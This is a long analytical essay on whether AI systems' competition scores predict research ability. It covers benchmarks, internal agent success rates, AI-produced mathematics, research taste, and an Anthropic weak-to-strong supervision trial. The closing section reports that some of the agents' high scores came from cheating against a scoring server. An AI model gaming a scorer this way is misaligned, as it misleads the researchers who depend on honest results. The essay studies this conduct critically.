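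A strong general factor is also compatible with large gaps in a model's abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call leading models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, and they want developers to measure this unevenness. If three models scored 60, 75 and 90 on an olympiad and completed 2, 4 and 6 out of 100 research tasks, the correlation would be perfect, but the best model would still fail 94 of the research tasks.

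METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, found a gap of this kind in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On competition mathematics, programming contests, science questions and software tasks, the best models had horizons of about 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

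AI systems' time horizons have grown at roughly the same pace in competition mathematics and computer use, but their computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is between five and seven doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. Competition results could be a similarly early sign of research ability, but nobody can tell from those results alone how long the delay would be.

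### Whether practice at mathematics carries over

The earlier sections suggested training a model on competition problems, changing nothing else, and seeing how its research changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) came fairly close to this experiment. It first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. For most of those that had become good at mathematics, little of that gain carried over to other areas, which included science questions, coding, planning and following instructions.

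Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. They trained some copies to imitate worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other areas too, while those trained by imitation often lost abilities they had started with.

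This is some of the best evidence that mathematical skill can transfer in AI systems, and it fits what OpenAI's olympiad team said about the value of general-purpose reinforcement learning. It also supports the earlier point that how well an olympiad score indicates general ability depends on how the system was trained.

However, none of the other areas in the experiment was research. The planning tasks and science questions have known answers. The model also had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that laboratories want to use for alignment work. Larger models may transfer more, because they have more general knowledge to use with the new reasoning habits. They may also gain less, if they already learned those habits in other training.

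### Tests made from AI research

Much of alignment research consists of machine-learning experiments, so tests built from such experiments should resemble it more than chemistry questions do. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The best system at launch, o1-preview, reached at least the bronze-medal standard in about 17% of them. These tasks are themselves competition problems, with a fixed dataset and a scoring rule, though each can take a person weeks.

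METR's RE-Bench, from the same year, has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a piece of AI software run faster. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a budget of two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high. The agents of 2024 found a decent solution quickly but gained little from extra time. Olympiads also reward speed, so a high Olympiad score would not have revealed this weakness.

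In PaperBench (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. They divided the work into 8,316 requirements that a marker could check individually, and weighted each by importance. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

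These results are out of date as measurements of AI ability, since by September 2026 OpenAI had agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks lasting days. But it still matters that research consists of many steps that depend on one another, as the benchmarks illustrate.

In its spring 2026 update to AstaBench, a set of tests for AI agents that do science, Ai2 (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an overall score of 58%. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, also described a case where an agent often completed 60–70% of the required steps but still failed to finish the whole task. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an agent succeeds at each with probability p. It finishes the project with probability p¹⁰:

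- At p = 0.90, it finishes about 35% of projects.
- At p = 0.95, it finishes about 60%.
- At p = 0.99, it finishes about 90%.

An agent that gets 90% on single problems looks nearly as good as one that gets 99%, but it is much less useful. The formula understates how well real agents do, because they can notice mistakes and go back. Still, it shows how small gains in reliability could bring large gains in research, even if they hardly change scores in a nearly saturated competition.

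### When a good score overstates the work

Research benchmarks can also mislead. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, because of contamination (test material getting into a model's training data) and design flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then examined another version, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If those tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a model that scored 80% would have passed some broken tasks by doing something other than good programming.

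Even when the tests work, code that passes them may not be usable. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read a sample of the agent's work and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. The code that passed had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or messy formatting, and METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix it.

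METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), with maintainers of the software as reviewers. They would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would ask a human colleague for changes but could not do so here, so the figure probably overstates how much of the work was worthless.

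A program that solves an olympiad problem gets full marks even if nobody can read it. A research team has to build on its code later, and has to trust the code's results when they indicate that a model is safe. An untested function that silently drops a tenth of the data damages that trust far more than bad formatting does, but competition marks don't penalise either.

### Agents at work in the laboratories

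In its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeeded without human intervention on tasks its own researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

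The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users).

Competition results would suggest the reverse. OpenAI's system beat every human at a programming contest that year, and no olympiad tests the monitoring of training runs. But contestants write short programs from scratch to a complete specification. Code for serving a model has to work with a large existing system, and the agent may need to know things about that system that nobody has written down. Monitoring mostly requires patience and a good memory for what can go wrong, which AI agents have. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, which could explain some of the gap regardless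 of the skills involved.

According to OpenAI's September report, people stepped in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up very little of the output. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and had grown by August, as had technical help and the monitoring of runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

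These success rates all depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Of two tasks that would each take a person three hours, one can be much harder for an agent than the other, and researchers learn which ones are worth delegating. The following example uses made-up numbers for 100 delegated tasks.

| | Tasks that suit agents | Tasks that don't | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26, with 60% success | 74, with 10% success | 23% |
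| October, with equally able agents | 72, with 60% success | 28, with 10% success | 46% |
| October, with much better agents | 10, with 82% success | 90, with 42% success | 46% |

The rise that OpenAI reported could have occurred even if the agents hadn't improved at all by October and researchers had learned what to give them, or if the agents had improved enormously and researchers had responded by giving them harder work. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Since its models did improve during 2026, I think better agents explain a good part of the rise, but I can't tell from the figures how much.

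OpenAI's method of counting successes in its September report also favours well-defined work. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Fixing a crashed experiment has a clear outcome, but alignment research involves many tasks that often don't, such as working out whether an odd result means anything.

The researchers value the agents highly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports that, by OpenAI's own account, people remain central to AI development.

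METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI, the main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

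Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that figure.

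If METR is right, agents that are good at well-defined problems have already made a large difference to real research. But METR measured that research's output by how fast new models improved on well-defined problems, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was getting better twice as fast at telling whether its models are honest.

### Where discovery has sped up

If AI is useful for research, discoveries should be arriving faster in at least some fields. In an August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR used public records of several kinds of discoveries to look for a change in the trend around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI.

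The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into a system. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Many of the extra flaws were minor. Of the 15 in cURL that METR could connect to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit also grew much more slowly than the number found.

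Mathematics had sped up too, though METR found it hard to say by how much. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. METR checked several established lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped settle in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

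METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making algorithms faster or more efficient. It followed seven long-running efforts, two of which are contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible. In the nanoGPT contest, which uses a small language model, AI had contributed five improvements that made up a fairly small share of the total progress. In the other, which uses image recognition, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and none of the gain came from a language model.

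METR had listed one of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, as showing no sign of acceleration. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. But in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The previous best bound was about 2.37. This was a famous problem with a precise statement, though, and the solution was a proof, so it is more like METR's mathematical examples than the effort to cut seconds from a training run.

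The nanoGPT result is difficult to explain if competition skill carries over to AI research. The contest is about as easy to grade by outcome as research gets, and making models cheaper to train is a large part of what AI companies do. METR was itself puzzled, and suggested that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, that optimisation may be harder for language models, or that its data on optimisation may be worse.

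Secrecy is another possibility, because a company that finds a faster way to train models has good reason not to disclose it. Google DeepMind did disclose that its AlphaEvolve system sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up made little difference overall. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models. Progress may therefore take longest to become public in the field where the laboratories use AI most.

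## Can AI systems choose problems and judge which results matter?

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could solve difficult research problems in mathematics as well as competition problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company began training on 28 August had by 21 September resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The critics' remaining argument is that research also involves choosing questions and judging which answers matter. OpenAI's results are weak evidence about whether AI systems can do either, because people had already done most of the choosing and judging.

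### Who chose the problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That comes to about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems the model was given.

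The results were reliable by the standards of new mathematics. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete proof in the proof checker Lean. Fourteen manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier work. The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

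Nor were these mostly lucky guesses at counterexamples, which made up only 78 of the 372 results. The rest were mostly general proofs.

OpenAI chose the questions it gave the model, and most of them were older than the company. People did very little while the model worked. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model had settled in May, was also older than the company. It came from a collection of problems by Paul Erdős that OpenAI was using to evaluate the model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

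Mathematicians have already judged that a famous open problem is worth solving. Someone thought of the question, others tried it and found it hard, and over the years mathematicians worked out what else would follow from an answer. A system that solves the problem benefits from that work. If it instead proved hundreds of correct statements that nobody had wondered about, few people would read them.

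### Who decided that the results were important

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the result matters. Mathematicians mostly rely on each other's opinions to judge that. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems sorted into tiers by importance. A solution counts as a "major advance" if the median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably make time to understand its outline. It counts as a "breakthrough" if the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it. Epoch AI relied on the opinions of mathematicians, most notably an editorial board, to apply these definitions.

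AI systems have ranked open problems by importance. Leech and colleagues note that the October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 problems on one such list. Such rankings are useful, but a system that has read the literature can rank famous problems by how mathematicians write about them. It is much harder to recognise an important question before anyone else has written about it.

People also disagree about what the results are worth. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and stated that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagined G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician whose strange new identities Hardy helped make known. The comparison is a little unfair to the association, which was responding to 722 papers released at once. Still, mathematicians had posed the questions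 in those papers, though they had not asked a company to answer them.

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expected the benefits to come once mathematicians understood the new ideas and used them elsewhere, unless people were content to leave that work to AI too. On this view, much of the judging happens after the proof, when someone works out which of the 372 solutions contain ideas worth reusing.

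### New ideas inside old problems

Research taste involves choosing both a question and an approach, and the October results are more impressive on the choice of approach.

One of them concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved that the strip contains no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which together rule out a quarter of the strip. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Calegari said that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

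The 199-page proof introduces a new sieve (a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those divisible by certain primes). Four other papers in the release cite the result, so the model produced a tool that was useful beyond the original problem. A computer verified the proof, but the sieve's originality is still a matter of opinion. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", and the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

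Another result answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. An obvious plan was to find a formula of a suitable kind that picks out the integers from the fractions, because the 1970 result would then carry over. Nobody could find such a formula, and the model's proof does not need one.

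A large part of what Gowers meant by strategic ability is giving up on an approach that many experts had favoured and finding another that works. The model seems to have this ability, at least in mathematics. It may have tried a hundred bad approaches before this one, but people also try bad approaches.

It is less clear whether the model ever chose its own question. If somebody at OpenAI asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the model itself decided that 7/8 was a worthwhile target, that would be a good example of taste in questions, but not if the prompt had named 7/8. The same uncertainty applies to the hundred or so problems that the model solved only in special cases, since some special cases are interesting and others are merely easy. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders usually can't tell who picked the target.

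### Small questions from working mathematicians

Mathematicians rarely work on famous problems, and a series of tests called First Proof uses more ordinary material. For the first round, in early 2026, its 11 organisers took ten lemmas, which are intermediate results proved on the way to a larger theorem, from their own unreleased papers. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that a model from OpenAI appeared to prove five of them and one from Google six. Together the two models solved about eight, at least in part. The best publicly available models had managed two, and outside groups combining several models added only one more. In the second round, the best AI model solved six out of ten problems.

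Some of these lemmas were hard. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the organisers solved them. But in each case a mathematician had already decided that the lemma was true and that it was needed to prove the larger theorem. Finding the right lemma is often most of the work, because a hard theorem can become manageable once somebody has seen which steps to take. First Proof tests how useful AI would be to a mathematician who has already found the right lemma.

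The models were also poor judges of their own answers. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that, besides the eight or so solutions, they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models overstated results from the literature and buried mistakes in tedious calculations. By October the error rate among released manuscripts was far lower, but OpenAI released manuscripts on only 372 of the 4,000 problems. The low error rate after this selection shows that the model and OpenAI's checks together could separate good proofs from bad ones. Lean makes checking answers much easier in mathematics than in most subjects.

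### When Claude looked for its own problems

In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he stopped pushing Claude towards the problems he had in mind and let it find ones that suited its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields.

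At first, these connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with experts in each field to steer the project towards questions their colleagues cared about. Claude could identify applications of a calculation to ecology, but an ecologist had to say which ones were interesting. This is close to what the critics of competitions would have predicted.

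*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), another guest post for Anthropic, describes a case in which an expert chose the problem. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a very heavy calculation in his former subfield, and he reports that Claude did it about a month later. He had picked a task that people knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach because of the amount of computation it required.

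These are two stories on a company's website, and neither was an experiment. A physicist without help might also have suggested dull questions to ecologists. But Schwartz's experience suggests that a system that generates questions can be useful to an expert who spends a few hours rejecting the unremarkable ones.

### Blind tests of research ideas

A fairer comparison would have experts judge ideas from people and AI systems without knowing which were which. Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran one in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 experts on language models to each write a research proposal, and had an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, so that the wording wouldn't reveal the writer. Seventy-nine expert reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

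The AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible. However, most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own ideas, so an expert's best idea of the year might well have done better.

Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on the experiments and writing a short paper that other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. On many measures, the human ideas ended up scoring higher.

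This result matters for Leike's plan, which relied on people finding it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to think of one. The first experiment's reviewers were specialists who read carefully, but they preferred ideas whose advantage disappeared once somebody had tried them. When Si and colleagues compared some reviewers' scores with others', agreement on which ideas were best and which were worst was 56%, where chance would give 50%. So a person trying to pick the one good idea in a hundred, before anyone has run an experiment, may not do much better than chance.

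The agent in these experiments used a model from mid-2024, so its ideas are weak evidence of how good ideas from GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would be. The finding about the reviewers should hold for longer, since people have changed less than models since 2024. If anything, a newer model would probably be better at making a weak idea sound promising.

### Predicting which idea will work

Another way to test taste is to ask people or models to forecast research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of research ideas from published papers, with both ideas in a pair evaluated on the same benchmark. A person or model reads descriptions of both ideas and predicts which one got the better result. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test used 1,585 pairs from papers that appeared after the models' training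 data ended, so that no model could have memorized the answers.

| Who predicted | Which pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained further on past results and able to look up papers | All 1,585 | 77% |
| OpenAI's o3, able to look up papers but without the extra training | All 1,585 | About 50% |
| The trained GPT-4.1 | A set on language processing | 64.4% |
| 25 human experts | The same set on language processing | 48.9% |
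| The trained GPT-4.1 | Unpublished ideas, some of them by an AI agent | 63.6% |

The comparison between o3 and the trained GPT-4.1 is the most useful evidence here about competition skill. o3 was far better than the base GPT-4.1 at competition mathematics, but it predicted which idea would work no better than chance. GPT-4.1 became good at this after training on about 6,000 earlier pairs. Competition skill therefore didn't give o3 the ability that GPT-4.1 gained from a fairly modest amount of relevant practice.

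The human experts did no better than o3, and the trained model judged ideas better than the experts on this narrow task. The experts had less information than a researcher who knows a project from the inside, and perhaps some of the pairs were very close. Still, AI systems should be compared with real scientists, who don't always know which idea will succeed.

The task is narrow because someone else had written both ideas and chosen the benchmark. A model that can predict which of two methods will raise a score could save a laboratory many wasted experiments, but this does not show that it can judge whether the score is worth raising. Published pairs also leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody wrote them up. The drop from 77% to about 64% on unpublished ideas suggests that part of the model's skill was specific to the published record, though a different mix of topics could also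 explain the drop.

### What scientists ask AI to do

Scientists' everyday use of AI gives a rough idea of which parts of research they trust it with. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of how scientists use AI.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to a research version of ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

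The article also gives a breakdown of the messages about ideas:

| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an idea the scientist already had | About 36% |
| Supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on | About 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | About 23% |
| Something else | About 6% |

In about seven messages out of ten, the question or idea came from the scientist. Liao and colleagues found that this depends on the stage of the work. When scientists are exploring a broad direction, they often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. When they are developing a specific research question, they usually supply it themselves and ask for improvements or criticism. They use ChatGPT much as they would a well-read colleague, welcoming its suggestions early on but deciding for themselves what the project is about.

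*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao considers it an open question how many of the ideas scientists ask AI for end up in papers. It also quotes the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who worries that AI will lead scientists to cluster around the same popular topics. The scientists in the study had all signed up for a free AI plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

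Anthropic studied 207,049 research sessions with Claude from August and September. Data analysis made up 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so it makes up a larger share of their Claude use than of their working time. Scientists surveyed by Anthropic ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis, but they used Claude much less for both.

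Scientists also use AI more for tasks it can do well. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could in theory do each research task, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Relative to the time researchers spend on them, tasks in the top fifth got two to four times as much use as average tasks, while those in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the pattern as scientists using AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest.

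Scientists don't use AI much for ideas, perhaps partly because its ideas are bad, but there are other reasons. A scientist may need only a few good questions a year, while the data for each takes months to analyse. Many people also became scientists because they enjoy thinking of questions, and would give up almost any other part of the job first. Agents also do very little high-level planning inside OpenAI, where researchers have better models and more practice with them.

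### Whether taste is a separate ability

Critics are partly right that research taste is separate from competition skill. The strongest evidence is that o3 could solve competition problems at a very high level but could not predict which of two research ideas would work. Schwartz's experience with Claude also supports this, though it covers only one project.

But the word "taste" covers several abilities, and the evidence differs between them. OpenAI's model chose good approaches to the Riemann zeta function and Hilbert's tenth problem. Training on hard mathematics gives a system a lot of practice at choosing approaches, because an approach either leads to a proof or doesn't, but no practice at choosing questions, because the questions are supplied. We should therefore expect better problem-solvers to have better taste in approaches, and the results of 2026 fit this. We have much less reason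 to expect better taste in questions.

Even a separate ability can be trained. GPT-4.1 learned to predict experimental results because the literature contains thousands of comparisons in which one method beat another. Someone could try to train taste in questions similarly, perhaps by having a model predict which papers other researchers will build on. That would teach the model what researchers find interesting, which is related to importance but not the same. A question can attract hundreds of papers because it is fashionable or easy to run experiments on. Alignment research also has a short record to learn from, as Carlsmith pointed out.

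### Whether many cheap attempts can replace taste

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in their work on weak-to-strong supervision, proposed that a diverse set of attempts might make up for a lack of taste. OpenAI's October release is probably the best example of this so far. A mathematician with a forty-year career might seriously attempt a few dozen problems, so choosing ones that are ready to be solved matters a great deal. OpenAI's model attempted 4,000 problems without having to choose this way, and failing on more than 3,600 did no harm.

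That worked because attempts were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, less than a month's salary for many mathematicians.

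The trade-off between taste and attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share p of a researcher's ideas would work, and that the ideas succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To get that chance up to 95%, the researcher needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Better taste means a higher p. The table compares three researchers, first when each attempt costs $1,000 of computing, then when each takes 100 hours of a person's time, as in the second experiment by Si and colleagues.

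| Share of ideas that work | Attempts needed | Cost at $1,000 each | Time at 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $299,000 | About 15 years |
| 10% | 29 | $29,000 | About 1.5 years |
| 30% | 9 | $9,000 | About 5 months |

A large AI company would care much more about the difference between five months and fifteen years than about the difference between $9,000 and $299,000. So many attempts can replace taste only where experiments are quick, which depends on the field. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made some stages of their work faster, but the delays had moved to physical experiments and to checking results. Laboratories with such a backlog would gain little from more ideas.

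The attempts also have to differ. In the first experiment by Si and colleagues, the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates. If 1% of ideas work, 299 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success when every idea is distinct, but only about a 14% chance when they contain just 15 distinct ideas. Newer agents may repeat themselves less, although loss of variety was also a problem in Anthropic's alignment trial.

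Quick, easy attempts help only if a reliable test can pick out the successes. Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and a test passes nine of the good ones. If the test also passes one bad idea in a thousand, about ten ideas get through, and nine of them are good. If it passes one bad idea in ten, 108 get through, and 99 of them are bad. Generating ten times as many ideas would leave that proportion unchanged, and someone would have to sort through about 1,080 ideas using the taste that the test was supposed to replace.

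In mathematics, Lean comes very close to the ideal test because it accepts no invalid proofs. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. This is quick for the result on the zeta function, since the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Few measures in alignment research are nearly as good.

Trying many approaches can replace good judgment about which ones to try when experiments take little time and compute and a trusted measure can score them. It can't replace good judgment about which questions to study in the same way, because the measure already reflects a choice of question. A laboratory could try 10,000 methods of reducing how often a model contradicts its private reasoning, and find an excellent one, without learning whether models that pass this test are honest in the situations that matter.

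## What happened when AI agents were given an alignment problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a trial in which nine AI agents worked for five days on an alignment research problem. They scored far higher than two of the company's researchers. But their best methods only partly carried over to other tasks, and some of the agents' high scores came from cheating.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

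The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for people and teaches a stronger one. It came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up their experiments in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy, w. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer new questions, train a strong model on those answers, mistakes included, and measure the strong model's accuracy, s.
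3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers and measure its accuracy, c. This is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher's score (w) and the ceiling (c) that the student closes, so the student's score is s = w + PGR × (c − w). If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4%.

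A student model can do better than its teacher because a strong model has already learned a great deal in earlier training, so the teacher's answers only have to show it which task to do. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the answers of a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse when the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, a type of task that Anthropic's agents later worked on.

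The comparison with people supervising a superhuman AI is imperfect. Such an AI will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at imitating its supervisors' mistakes. A strong model in these experiments has seen far less of a small model's mistakes, so it may avoid copying them more easily.

### How the trial worked

For the April trial, Wen and colleagues used two small models that anyone can download. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, but a training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

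In the main task, the student read two chatbot replies and had to pick the one that people preferred. Wen and colleagues also prepared two other tasks, one on judging whether solutions to maths problems were right and one on judging computer programs. Each test included some questions that were harder than the training data or came from different sources, to check that the student had learned something general.

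Each of the nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a separate workspace and working code for several existing methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's programs. Nobody told them what steps to follow. They could send the student's predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR.

Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and the trial cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

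### How fair the comparison was

The agents spent much more time on the problem. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The difference in cost was smaller. In a later trial, Anthropic's researchers paid human participants $150 an hour, and at that rate the two researchers' time would cost $16,800, excluding computing.

For a laboratory planning its budget, the agents were a much better use of roughly the same money. The trial is weaker evidence that they were better researchers. The two people might have done far better than 0.23 with 800 hours, particularly if they had also been inventing methods. They spent their week tuning old methods, and the agents then started with the code for those.

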